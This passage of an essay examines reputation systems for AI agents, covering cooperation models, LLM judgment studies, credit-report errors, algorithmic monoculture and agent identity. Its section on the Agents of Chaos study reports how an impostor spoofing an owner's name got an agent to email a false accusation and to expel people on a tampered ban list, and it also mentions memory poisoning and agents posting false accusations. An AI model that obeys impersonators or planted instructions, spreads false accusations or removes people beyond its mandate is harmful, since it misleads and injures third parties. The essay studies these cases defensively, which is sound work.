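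Suppose 70 per cent of agents think well of a translator and 30 per cent don't. Two agents picked at random will disagree about it 42 per cent of the time. If agents copy each other's opinions at random when they talk, this falls to 15 per cent after one conversation per agent and to 2 per cent after three. The copying makes agents agree without making them more accurate, because the share who approve stays at 70 per cent on average. If it goes on until everyone agrees, there is a 70 per cent chance that they all approve of the translator and a 30 per cent chance that they all reject it.

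A public institution, such as a registry that issues one verdict, removes disagreement at once, but its errors affect every agent. Suppose each of 100 buyers has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the translator's last job. If each buyer judges separately, about five will wrongly refuse the translator, which can still sell to the other 95. If the registry decides for all of them with the same error rate, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 refuse. The average number of wrong refusals is five in both cases, but a single mistake can put a sound translator out of business only when the registry decides.

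In the donation game, an agent can recover from such a mistake because it still gets turns as donor, whereas an excluded translator gets no new jobs.

The registry could lower its error rate by asking several observers. If three observers each err 5 per cent of the time, a majority verdict is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. But this requires three times as many observations, and it works only if the observers err independently. Three agents that run on the same model may well misread the same job in the same way.

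Another remedy is to replace "good" and "bad" with a graded score. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for settings where agents' views of each other are private and noisy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5, each refusal lowers the score by one point, and agents help anyone with at least 3. An agent with a score of 5 still gets help after two of its actions are misread as refusals, but so does a freeloader that starts at 5 and refuses twice.

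*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that if reputations respond less to observed behaviour, help has to be worth more relative to what the helper gives up for cooperation to remain stable. The paper also says that keeping track of such fine-grained reputations is an excessive burden for people, but this matters much less for software.

Forgiving some bad acts at random is less promising. Occasional forgiveness works well between two partners who keep meeting, but it doesn't fix the leading eight norms when agents' views of each other are private. It also helps freeloaders, not just agents that others have misjudged.

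Agents could also go back to image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, so a disagreement about one agent doesn't lead to disagreements about those who deal with it. In simulations by Pires and colleagues with private views, help stayed at a moderate level only under norms close to image scoring and fell to almost none under the norm closest to stern judging. But under image scoring, agents lose standing whenever they refuse to help a cheat.

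### Which rules language models apply

Agents built on language models may already have their own rules for judging others. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person (the donor) helping or refusing to help another (the recipient). Each description stated what the model already thought of the recipient, and the model had to judge the donor as good or bad.

All but one of the models, the small and old Llama 2 7B, generally approved of people who helped a good recipient and disapproved of those who refused one. They disagreed much more about bad recipients:

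- Most models approved of helping them and varied in how they judged a refusal, which puts these models between image scoring and standing. Newer and larger versions were usually closer to standing.
- Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging.
- Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning.
- Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

Two agents could therefore observe the same refusal correctly and still judge the donor differently. Hilbe's simulations don't include this source of disagreement, because all the agents in them that judge others use the same norm.

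Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the situation mattered even more. Extra instructions could also change the verdicts. Telling models that their goal was to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring. Asking them to imagine themselves in the donor's place moved Phi-4 towards standing but Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning. An operator that adds a sentence about empathy to its agent's instructions could thus make the agent harsher without realising it.

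These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results for particular models are out of date. The models also only judged stories about people, whereas in two other projects, RepuNet and ALIGN, models gave each other reputations that then affected them.

### RepuNet: choosing partners by reputation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (AAMAS 2026) uses a reputation system called RepuNet. After each interaction, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent then decides whether to keep a link to that partner for future interactions. It can also gossip about the partner to one other agent, which rates how credible the gossip is and may cut its own link to the partner.

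The experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, with five runs of each scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents do best jointly if both cooperate, but each can gain by exploiting the other. The other scenarios were a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which the partner could break its promise to share the profits. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds:

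| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from agents' records of their own dealings, and gossip added only two to four points. One reason may be that gossip contained few warnings. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of it was positive.

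The agents cut off bad partners. Network snapshots show cooperative agents forming dense clusters and leaving those with low reputations isolated, though the snapshots come from one run per scenario. Agents that cooperated more also had better reputations in all three scenarios, which is some evidence that the cuts were accurate. But the paper doesn't report how many cooperative agents lost their links by mistake.

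Half of the agents were told to be altruistic and cooperative, and the other half to put their own interests first. The altruists alone can't explain the results, because the version with 9 per cent cooperation also had ten of them. And if all agents played equally often, 93 per cent cooperation means the selfish half cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. Still, the altruists may have been needed to start cooperation, and the paper reports no run without them.

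The instructions also shaped what counted as a good reputation by telling agents to rate each other on trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", meaning willingness to help and cooperate. The experiment therefore shows that agents can act on a cooperative standard they were given.

### ALIGN: public messages among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects to the seeded altruists. In its system, ALIGN, the instructions describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The main test was a donation game with nine agents, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. Each pair met only once, so no agent could repay a favour directly. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

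All agents read the same log of messages, so ALIGN is closer to the models with a shared view than to Hilbe's private ones. In some versions, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1. The game lasted 36 rounds, although the agents' instructions said it would continue indefinitely. These are the shares of rounds in which donors helped, averaged over five runs:

| Model | No messages | Written messages | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
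| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |

The results for the last three models varied a lot between runs. The gap between the two right-hand columns is a warning for registries like ERC-8004, where reports have no common scale. The figure for o4-mini rose from 20 to 99 per cent when there was agreement on what a 1 meant.

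The stronger reasoning models seem to have helped because doing so increased their own payoffs. Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation through public messages if the game has no known end and γ ≥ *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to one now. An agent that alternates between giving and receiving help earns −*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + …, which is at least zero when γ*b* ≥ *c*. Nowak and Sigmund's condition uses the same ratio, *c*/*b*, but compares it with the probability of knowing a reputation instead of with γ.

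In this game the threshold is 0.2. With γ at 0.1, DeepSeek's reasoning mode never helped and o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.5, they helped 80 and 97 per cent of the time respectively. GPT-4o mini always helped at both settings. It also helped 96 per cent of the time in a game with a known last round, where self-interested agents should never help, so its high score in the table is weak evidence that it responds to reputation.

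The instructions drew attention to reputation, though they didn't tell agents to cooperate. Donors learned that a permanent public message would follow, and recipients had to consider whether the donor was trustworthy. The standard instructions also explained how to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Leaving out this explanation lowered Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 94 to 58 per cent and raised Gemini's from 60 to 91, while the strongest models' rates hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have picked up human ideas about reputation and punishment in training.

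A simulated market with six sellers and six buyers is closer to the accounting firm's situation. Sellers could save money by supplying poor quality, and buyers posted public reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent. With o4-mini, that share was already 82 per cent without reviews and barely changed with them, but reviews raised the share of purchases in which buyers chose the more expensive customised products from 27 to 72 per cent.

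Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents in the donation game would cut off a bad partner. They added an agent that never helped and never posted, and the others helped it less as its refusals accumulated. In another test, two colluding agents refused everyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience.

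The paper does not report how often agents refused a partner that deserved help. In the main test, every donor using DeepSeek's reasoning mode helped, so there were no wrongful refusals. Donors running on weaker models refused many times, and some of the messages behind those refusals may have been false. In one case, an agent called Jack helped an agent running on Qwen3. The recipient then announced that Jack had refused, condemned him, and advised everyone to withhold help from him until he changed his behavior.

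## How a wrong record spreads, in credit reports and among agents

The false accusation against Jack started with one agent, but every other agent could read it in the shared log. Credit reporting has a similar weakness on a much larger scale, because lenders, landlords and insurers that know nothing else about a person may all rely on the same file.

### From a missed payment to a refusal

A *credit score* is a number that estimates how likely somebody is to repay a debt. In the United States, it is the product of four steps:

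1. Lenders send records of loans and payments to credit bureaus. The three nationwide bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.
2. Each bureau works out which person a record belongs to and merges it into that person's file. It also adds bankruptcies from public records.
3. A formula, such as the one from the company FICO, turns the file into a score.
4. Lenders, landlords and insurers use the score or the full report to accept people, refuse them or set a price. Many employers also check reports on job applicants.

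This is much like the cycle for agents, except for the second step. A buyer that rates an agent on ERC-8004 gives the agent's registry number, whereas a bureau may have to identify a person from a name, an address and a date of birth.

Suppose Maria Garcia pays all her bills on time. Her bank might still record a payment as late (wrong data), or a credit bureau might put another Maria Garcia's unpaid loan in her file (a mixed file). A company might also search an outside list for her name and attach somebody else's entry to her report (a mistaken match). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, discusses such errors in its advisory opinion *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), which cites an estimate that more than 25,000 people in the country are called Maria Garcia.

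The formula then gives Maria a low score because of the false entry. A lender refuses her a car loan, a landlord turns her down and an insurer charges her more. All three decisions come from the same mistake, though they look independent. A mistake by the bank can reach every bureau the bank reports to, but if one bureau mixed up two files, the other two may still have her record right.

### How often credit reports are wrong

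The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, measured this in a study it published in 2012. It chose 1,001 people to match the general public, and a study associate helped them go through 2,968 of their credit reports. They disputed the errors that could affect their credit standing, and FICO recalculated their scores. The results were:

| Finding | Share of people |
| --- | --- |
| Found an error that might affect their score | 1 in 4 |
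| Had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute | 1 in 5 |
| Saw their score change after corrections | Slightly over 1 in 10 |
| Had an error that could make loans or insurance cost more | 1 in 20 |
| Had a score change of more than 25 points | About 1 in 20 |
| Had a score change of more than 100 points | 1 in 250 |

So most errors were harmless, but one person in 20 is still a lot of people in a country where nearly every lender checks these files. The study could also have missed errors that people didn't notice or that a bureau refused to correct. insideARM reports that in a follow-up study, most people with an unresolved dispute still believed their report was wrong.

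Of the individual reports, 2.2 per cent had an error serious enough to affect prices. That is about 65 reports belonging to about 50 people, so most of these people had the error at only one bureau. A lender that compared two bureaus' reports could have noticed the discrepancy.

More recent CFPB data covers complaints rather than errors. In 2020, companies responded to more than 191,000 complaints about incorrect information on a report, about 68 per cent of all the credit reporting complaints they responded to. Some people complain more than once and others never do, so the number of complaints doesn't show whether reports have become more or less accurate since 2012.

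### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife to buy a car. They agreed on the terms, and the dealership ran a credit check. The salesman then told Ramirez that he was on "a terrorist list" and that Nissan wouldn't sell to him. His wife bought the car in her own name.

The credit report came from TransUnion. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the first page had an alert that Ramirez's name matched the US Treasury's OFAC sanctions list. It gave two supposed matches, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. The report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976. Anyone who compared the dates could have seen the mistake, but the salesman refused to check further.

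TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002 to clients that feared fines for dealing with a listed person. Its supplier's software compared only first and last names, and at first it counted similar names, such as "Cortez" and "Cortes", as matches. For tax liens, bankruptcies and other data, TransUnion checked at least one more detail, such as an address or a date of birth.

TransUnion had already lost a case over a false alert. Sandra Cortez sued in 2005 after one delayed her car purchase for hours, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010. TransUnion then changed "match" to "potential match" and began requiring identical names, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

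Even a false alert rate of 0.5 per cent is high when real matches are rare. Suppose a million people apply for credit and ten are on the sanctions list. If the software flags all ten and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, it produces about 5,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 500 is correct. TransUnion's record may have been worse, since it couldn't show that any alert it had sold was correct.

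Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, himself included, who had false alerts and had asked TransUnion for their credit reports between January and July 2011. The total number of false alerts was presumably larger, because the case didn't include people who hadn't asked. During those seven months, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 to possible lenders and sent nothing about the other 6,332 to third parties.

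A jury awarded more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate alerts. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* explains that the majority held that a false entry in an internal file isn't a concrete harm if nobody else receives it. The court assumed for the sake of argument that TransUnion had been careless and decided who had suffered enough harm to bring a claim, without approving the matching method.

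This distinction makes some sense, because a wrong record does its damage when somebody acts on it. But any of the 6,332 could have had the same experience the next time they tried to buy a car, and they had avoided it only because they hadn't applied for anything yet. The four dissenting judges thought that Congress had given these consumers a right to accurate files, and that the court should not have taken it away.

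False matches also hit some groups harder than others. According to the CFPB, 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic Americans, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans. The CFPB concluded in 2021 that matching by name alone breaks the law on credit reporting, but withdrew that opinion in May 2025. Since July 2017, the three nationwide bureaus' own stricter rules have required every public record they accept to include a name, an address, and either a Social Security number or a date of birth.

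### One hundred separate errors or one shared error

As in the earlier example of a registry that decides for 100 buyers, sharing a record can make mistakes more harmful without making them more frequent. Suppose 100 buyers each wrongly refuse a sound agent 2 per cent of the time. The table compares several ways for them to decide, assuming that separate buyers and separate lists err independently:

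| How the buyers decide | Average number that refuse a sound agent | Sound agents that all 100 refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each judges separately | 2 | Practically none |
| All use one list with a 2% error rate | 2 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 use one such list and 50 use another | 2 | 1 in 2,500 |
| All refuse an agent that is on either list | 4 | 1 in 25 |
| All refuse only an agent that is on both lists | 0.04 | 1 in 2,500 |

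When buyers judge separately, the chance that all 100 refuse a sound agent is 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. About 13 per cent of sound agents lose no buyers, and fewer than 2 per cent lose more than five. When buyers share one list, 98 per cent of sound agents lose no buyers, so most are better off, but the other 2 per cent lose all 100.

A shared list may still be worth having if it is more accurate than buyers' separate judgments. Suppose buyers judging on their own would wrongly refuse a sound agent 5 per cent of the time, and a shared list would do so 2 per cent of the time. The list reduces wrong refusals overall, but every buyer now refuses the same one in 50 sound agents, whereas almost no sound agent was refused by every buyer before.

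The last two rows show that a second list can help or hurt, depending on how buyers use it. Excluding only agents that appear on both lists protects sound agents but lets more cheats through. If each list independently catches 90 per cent of cheats, 81 per cent will be on both and 99 per cent on at least one. If the second list copies its entries from the first, it adds no protection, and one sound agent in 50 is still wrongly excluded.

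### What research on shared algorithms adds

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each user alone.

An invented example shows how this apparent paradox can arise. Two firms each want to hire one translator full-time, and three are available, two good and one bad. The firms choose in turn. A firm that judges for itself ranks the bad translator first 10 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 50 per cent. A shared tool ranks that translator first 5 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 55 per cent, so a firm would do better with the tool if it were the only one hiring.

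If both firms use the tool, they hire its top two, so the bad translator gets a job unless the tool ranks it last. The bad translator is hired 45 per cent of the time this way. If both firms judge for themselves, the first hires the bad translator 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise the second firm chooses between the bad translator and the remaining good one, and it picks wrongly 30 per cent of the time (the 10 per cent when it ranks the bad one first, plus half of the 40 per cent when it ranks the bad one second). The total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37 per cent. The firms' own judgement is less accurate than the tool, but it leads to fewer bad hires because the second firm makes a separate assessment.

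*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. In its tests, systems that shared training data produced more of it, so decision-makers' errors can overlap even when they use different programs.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) then studied real decisions, using data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data covered 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A separate model for each position either recommended an applicant or didn't, and employers typically rejected those it didn't recommend.

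Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none of them. On average, the models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If each application had that chance of rejection, independently of the rest, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten. The comparison is rough, because some positions are stricter than others and some people apply for jobs that don't suit them. But Bommasani and colleagues also found more total rejection than independent decisions would predict. In an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large US firms, by contrast, assuming independence predicted the rate of total rejection very accurately.

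Part of the reason is that 42 of the models screened people for more than one company. Another likely reason is that twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore have the same result used by several employers.

Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates everywhere, and the study didn't test whether the games predict good work. But when Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model, each applicant got at least one recommendation. People who apply widely but not everywhere could still miss it. In a simulation, they needed 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

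Using different language models adds only limited variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random. Again, some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, but 20 buyers' agents that run on different models shouldn't count as 20 independent opinions.

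Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job, and sharing an algorithm only changes which ten. Hedden and Raghavan grant that more people would be shut out if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms.

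I find this convincing for jobs but less so for AI agents.

A gate is a fixed threshold of this kind, and one translation agent can serve many buyers at once. A hundred translation jobs could go to 100 agents or to ten, so the number of jobs doesn't determine how many agents get no work. Buyers may hardly notice that an agent has been excluded, since another translator does the work, but the excluded agent's operator will.

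Hedden and Raghavan also point out that sharing has an advantage, because bias is easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in 90. The same goes for a wrong entry on a shared list, where one correction can reach all 100 buyers, provided they don't keep using old copies.

### An accusation that an agent passed on

AI agents can damage a reputation through ordinary email as well as through lists and scores, which at least have a fixed format. In the *Agents of Chaos* case, an impostor got an agent to circulate an invented accusation by email. In that study, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord.

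Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5, had an owner called Chris. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In a channel where Ash and the researcher had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, Ash couldn't see that history and accepted the name. Ash made much the same mistake as TransUnion, relying on a name when a better identifier was available.

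After the two weeks, a researcher used this trick again. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to post about it on Moltbook. Ash sent the email, and within minutes several people in the study wrote to ask about it.

The account suspension kept the accusation off Moltbook, and the study documents no agent that repeated it. The case shows that one deceived agent can send a false accusation to many readers at once, but it leaves open whether the accusation would have kept spreading and whether Ash would have sent it without a direct order.

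In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a set of rules and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a table of "banned members" with alleged offences such as violence. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the Discord server, including members of the research team. Ash also shared the link to the rules with another agent without being told to.

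Agents in the study didn't pass on everything. One decoded the instructions hidden in a fake system alert and refused to post it on Moltbook. The instructions were for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false story about data loss.

### A warning that helped

Case 16 of the study shows why stopping agents from warning each other would be a mistake. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a channel they shared.

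Nobody had told the agents to share information, but Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher had tried the same thing on both of them. She had started with a normal conversation about research, then asked for lists of files, and finally asked the agents to move some files. Mira agreed that it had missed the pattern, asked their owner for guidance, and said it would stop accepting such requests from her.

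Doug's warning differed from Ash's email in ways that matter for any network of agents. Doug described firsthand experience, which Mira could check against its own conversation with the same person. Mira responded by refusing one kind of request, without cutting off all contact. The people who got Ash's email had no dealings of their own to compare it with, and a false name hid the real source.

With a shared warning, later targets don't have to learn from their own losses. If a dishonest translator cheats one new buyer a day and half of its victims report it, a network that acts on the first report will have two victims on average. Without shared reports, the translator could cheat every buyer.

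The agents' judgments are no longer independent. A third agent that sees that Doug and Mira both distrust the researcher might count two judgments, although Mira changed its mind because of Doug. If Doug had been wrong, Mira's agreement would have made the mistake look better supported.

### Corroboration and traceable sources

In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) discuss systems in which each agent regularly passes information to a few random others. Such systems spread false information as readily as true. They suggest that agents should pass on where a claim came from and how confident the source is, and should accept a claim only if it passes checks or several peers back it up. The paper is a research agenda, and they haven't tested the proposal.

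In the example of the dishonest translator, a network that waits for a second report will have four victims on average instead of two. That may be acceptable for $40 translations. For payroll, it would make more sense to hold back large payments after the first report and wait for the second before excluding anyone.

The second report also has to be independent, which two agents in *Agents of Chaos*, Doug and Mira, overlooked. A researcher emailed them, claimed to be their owner Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rightly suspected a trick, and one praised the other's verdict as "good redundancy". But both had checked the story by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. If the email had been true, they would both have been wrong for the same reason.

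Agents can spot this kind of overlap only if they know where each claim came from. A useful warning about a translator would give the translator's registry number, the payment or task involved, the date, and the agent that had the bad experience. Anyone forwarding the warning would leave these details unchanged, as Jøsang advises for recommendations. A buyer that gets the same warning from five agents could then trace it to one corrupted file. If the first agent withdraws its complaint, the others would also know which warnings to drop.

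Naming the sender isn't enough, though. Everyone who got Ash's email knew Ash had sent it, but that didn't lead them to the impostor. A signature from the original source would help more, but it would only prove who made the accusation.

The accused party also needs to be able to trace the claim. According to the FTC, US law requires a lender or employer that turns somebody down because of a credit report to tell them so, and to explain that they can get a free copy from the bureau that supplied it and dispute any errors. An agent that fails a gate could likewise receive the name of the registry and the reports that counted against it.

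This works only if the accused sees the same record as everyone else. When Ramirez called TransUnion, staff repeatedly told him there was no alert on his report. The copy they sent him didn't show one either, because TransUnion removed the alerts from consumers' copies and mentioned them in a separate letter that didn't explain how to dispute them.

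## Newcomers, altered agents and the return of the excluded

Ramirez could complain to TransUnion, but he couldn't change his identity. An AI agent with a bad record often can, because its operator only has to register a new name. This helps the translator that lost its customers over a corrupted file, but it would help just as much if the translator had taken prepayments and never delivered. Buyers who see the new name can't tell which of these happened, or whether the agent is honest and on its first day.

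### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the losses this uncertainty causes. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player that cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see a name's history, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a real newcomer.

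When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everybody except those who broke this rule in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take its 2 points, change its name and meet another trusting partner. Players could instead agree that everyone stops cooperating for good after a single act of cheating. That deters cheats, but in a large group somebody will soon cheat by accident and end all cooperation.

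What does work is making newcomers pay *dues*. Newcomers always cooperate with established players, who cheat them with probability *q*. For a large group with hardly any mistakes, the logic goes:

1. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and then has a chance *q* of getting −1 instead of 1. Its expected first-round payoff is 1 − 2*q*(1 − α).
2. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α, and then has a chance *q* of getting 2 instead of 1. It expects 1 + *q*α.
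3. Starting over under a new name costs the difference, *q*(2 − α), but only if the player is still there in the next round, which has probability 1 − α.

Cheating gains 1 point, so it stops paying when:

(1 − α) × *q* × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, *q* has to be about 0.58. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 points in its first round, while an established player expects to gain 1.06. The average over all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a fifth leave each round, the average drops to 0.89.

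Friedman and Resnick prove that when the group is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Most cooperation therefore survives when players can freely take new names, but honest newcomers are treated worse as a result.

Newcomers' dues needn't involve cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and traders of Magic cards, who expect the person without a reputation to send a card first. A new translation agent could deliver the invoices before the accounting firm pays, or charge $30 instead of $40. EigenTrust's 10 per cent chance for unknown peers lets newcomers get work without dues, but returning cheats get the same chance.

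### Charging for a name

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, and nobody would have to treat newcomers badly. In the example with α = 0.1, a fee worth 1.11 points is enough to deter cheating. But players value money differently. Friedman and Resnick consider a group in which money worth one point to a poor player is worth only a hundredth of a point to a rich one. A fee that deters the rich player is then worth about 111 points to the poor player, who earns only about 10 points over an average stay of ten rounds and so won't join. A fee low enough for the poor player to join would not deter the rich one from cheating.

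The translation market would have a similar problem. If a cheat can take one prepaid $40 job per name, a $40 fee for each new name removes its profit. But an honest translator that makes $3 a job needs 14 jobs to earn the fee back, and may never get that many. A refundable deposit is easier on honest agents, but some authority has to decide who forfeits it.

Friedman and Resnick's other solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one per setting, such as a marketplace, and uses a cryptographic signature that hides which identifier belongs to whom. People can still use ordinary names, but others treat those as untrustworthy. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without revealing anyone's real identity.

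For AI agents, the intermediary would have to count operators, since one operator can run any number of programs, and it would also have to deal with operators that set up new companies. The better such a scheme works, the more harm a false accusation does, because a wrongly accused agent cannot escape it by changing its name.

### The same name, a different agent

An agent can change even if its name is permanent. If the first translator earned its 0.90 with an expensive model and its operator then switches to a cheap one, the name, key and score stay the same. An agent can also keep a bad score after its operator fixes the fault that caused it. The example name in Agent Name Service includes a version number, which helps only if operators change it whenever the agent's behaviour might change.

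Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this makes reputation unworkable for agents built on language models. They list eight conditions that they think reputation needs:

- The rated party persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It keeps interacting with others, so it has a future to protect.
- Both it and the community remember what happened.
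- Others can observe its conduct or get reliable reports of it.
- A loss of standing hurts it.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others see it punished and learn from that.

People meet these conditions, on this account, because they have bodies that persist, suffer and can't be copied. Hu and colleagues then name four features of language-model agents that undermine them:

| Feature | What it means for the translator | Main conditions it undermines |
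| --- | --- | --- |
| Modular assembly | The operator can swap its model, instructions, tools or memory | Persistence, predictable behaviour |
| Fluid persona | New instructions, or just a long conversation, can change how it behaves | Predictable behaviour, useful observation |
| Detachable memory | Its model doesn't learn from jobs, and the operator can wipe or edit its stored notes | Memory, sensitivity to punishment, learning from others' punishment |
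| Easy copying | An identical copy can start under another name within seconds | Persistence, expensive identity |

In one cited study, an attack using only ordinary queries planted false memories in agents with 98.2 per cent success. In another, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, and Hu and colleagues think it is harder to assign to AI agents, because an agent's different versions don't even share a body.

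They conclude that agents "should not be trusted—they should be watched". They propose replacing after-the-fact ratings with three measures: tying each agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, checking its actions against declared rules as it works, and automatically restricting or stopping it when it breaks them. The argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has explored how the three measures would interact in practice.

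### Scoring the operator

Hu and colleagues answer the objection that AI models are becoming more stable by arguing that this stability belongs to one configuration, which the operator can replace. They grant that models that keep learning might remember a punishment, but say that the behaviour of such models would also shift more. They also accept that human identity changes, but point out that people can't be copied or reset to an earlier state.

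Hu and colleagues' reply about companies is less helpful to their case. Companies have no bodies either, yet company reputations work. Hu and colleagues explain this by the owners, managers and employees who lose money or jobs when a company's reputation suffers. The same explanation covers an agent with a known operator. The translator doesn't have to feel anything when it loses $1,500 a year, as long as its operator notices the loss and fixes the translator. Even if the operator does nothing, buyers benefit from going elsewhere.

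Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem can discipline people even when they deal with each other under separate online identities. The effect is weaker, they argue, when people can abandon an identity with a damaged reputation.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators to account works for today's services, but they expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents and the person at the top of the chain takes the blame for things they barely understand or control. In the extreme case, there is nobody at the top, because the agent pays for its own computing or its operator has abandoned it. These are real problems, but a buyer can refuse agents that have no identifiable operator. An accounting firm, for example, has little reason to send its invoices to an agent that nobody answers for.

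The harder problem is that an operator's score is too coarse to distinguish between its agents. If one company runs an excellent translator and a careless payroll agent, a shared score will underrate the translator and overrate the payroll agent. The company could also put its riskier agents under a subsidiary, which brings back the ownership problem that sanctions rules have.

### Scoring the configuration

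A score could instead belong to one verified combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. Hu and colleagues propose something close to this, which is to reset an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes. An agent could then still have a reputation between changes, although they conclude that reputation can't apply to such agents.

Fully resetting an agent's record whenever its configuration changes penalises good agents and helps bad ones. A translator that gets five reports a week and updates its instructions every Friday would never have more than about five reports. If its memory counts as part of the configuration, every job could make it a newcomer again. An agent with a terrible record could erase it by changing one word of its instructions. Hu and colleagues recognise the question of how fine-grained the check should be but leave it open.

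One compromise is to keep the old reports and count them for less. Suppose a translator with 90 good reports out of 100 changes its model, and only two of its next five jobs are good:

| Treatment of the old reports | Score after five jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Full weight | 92/105 = 0.88 |
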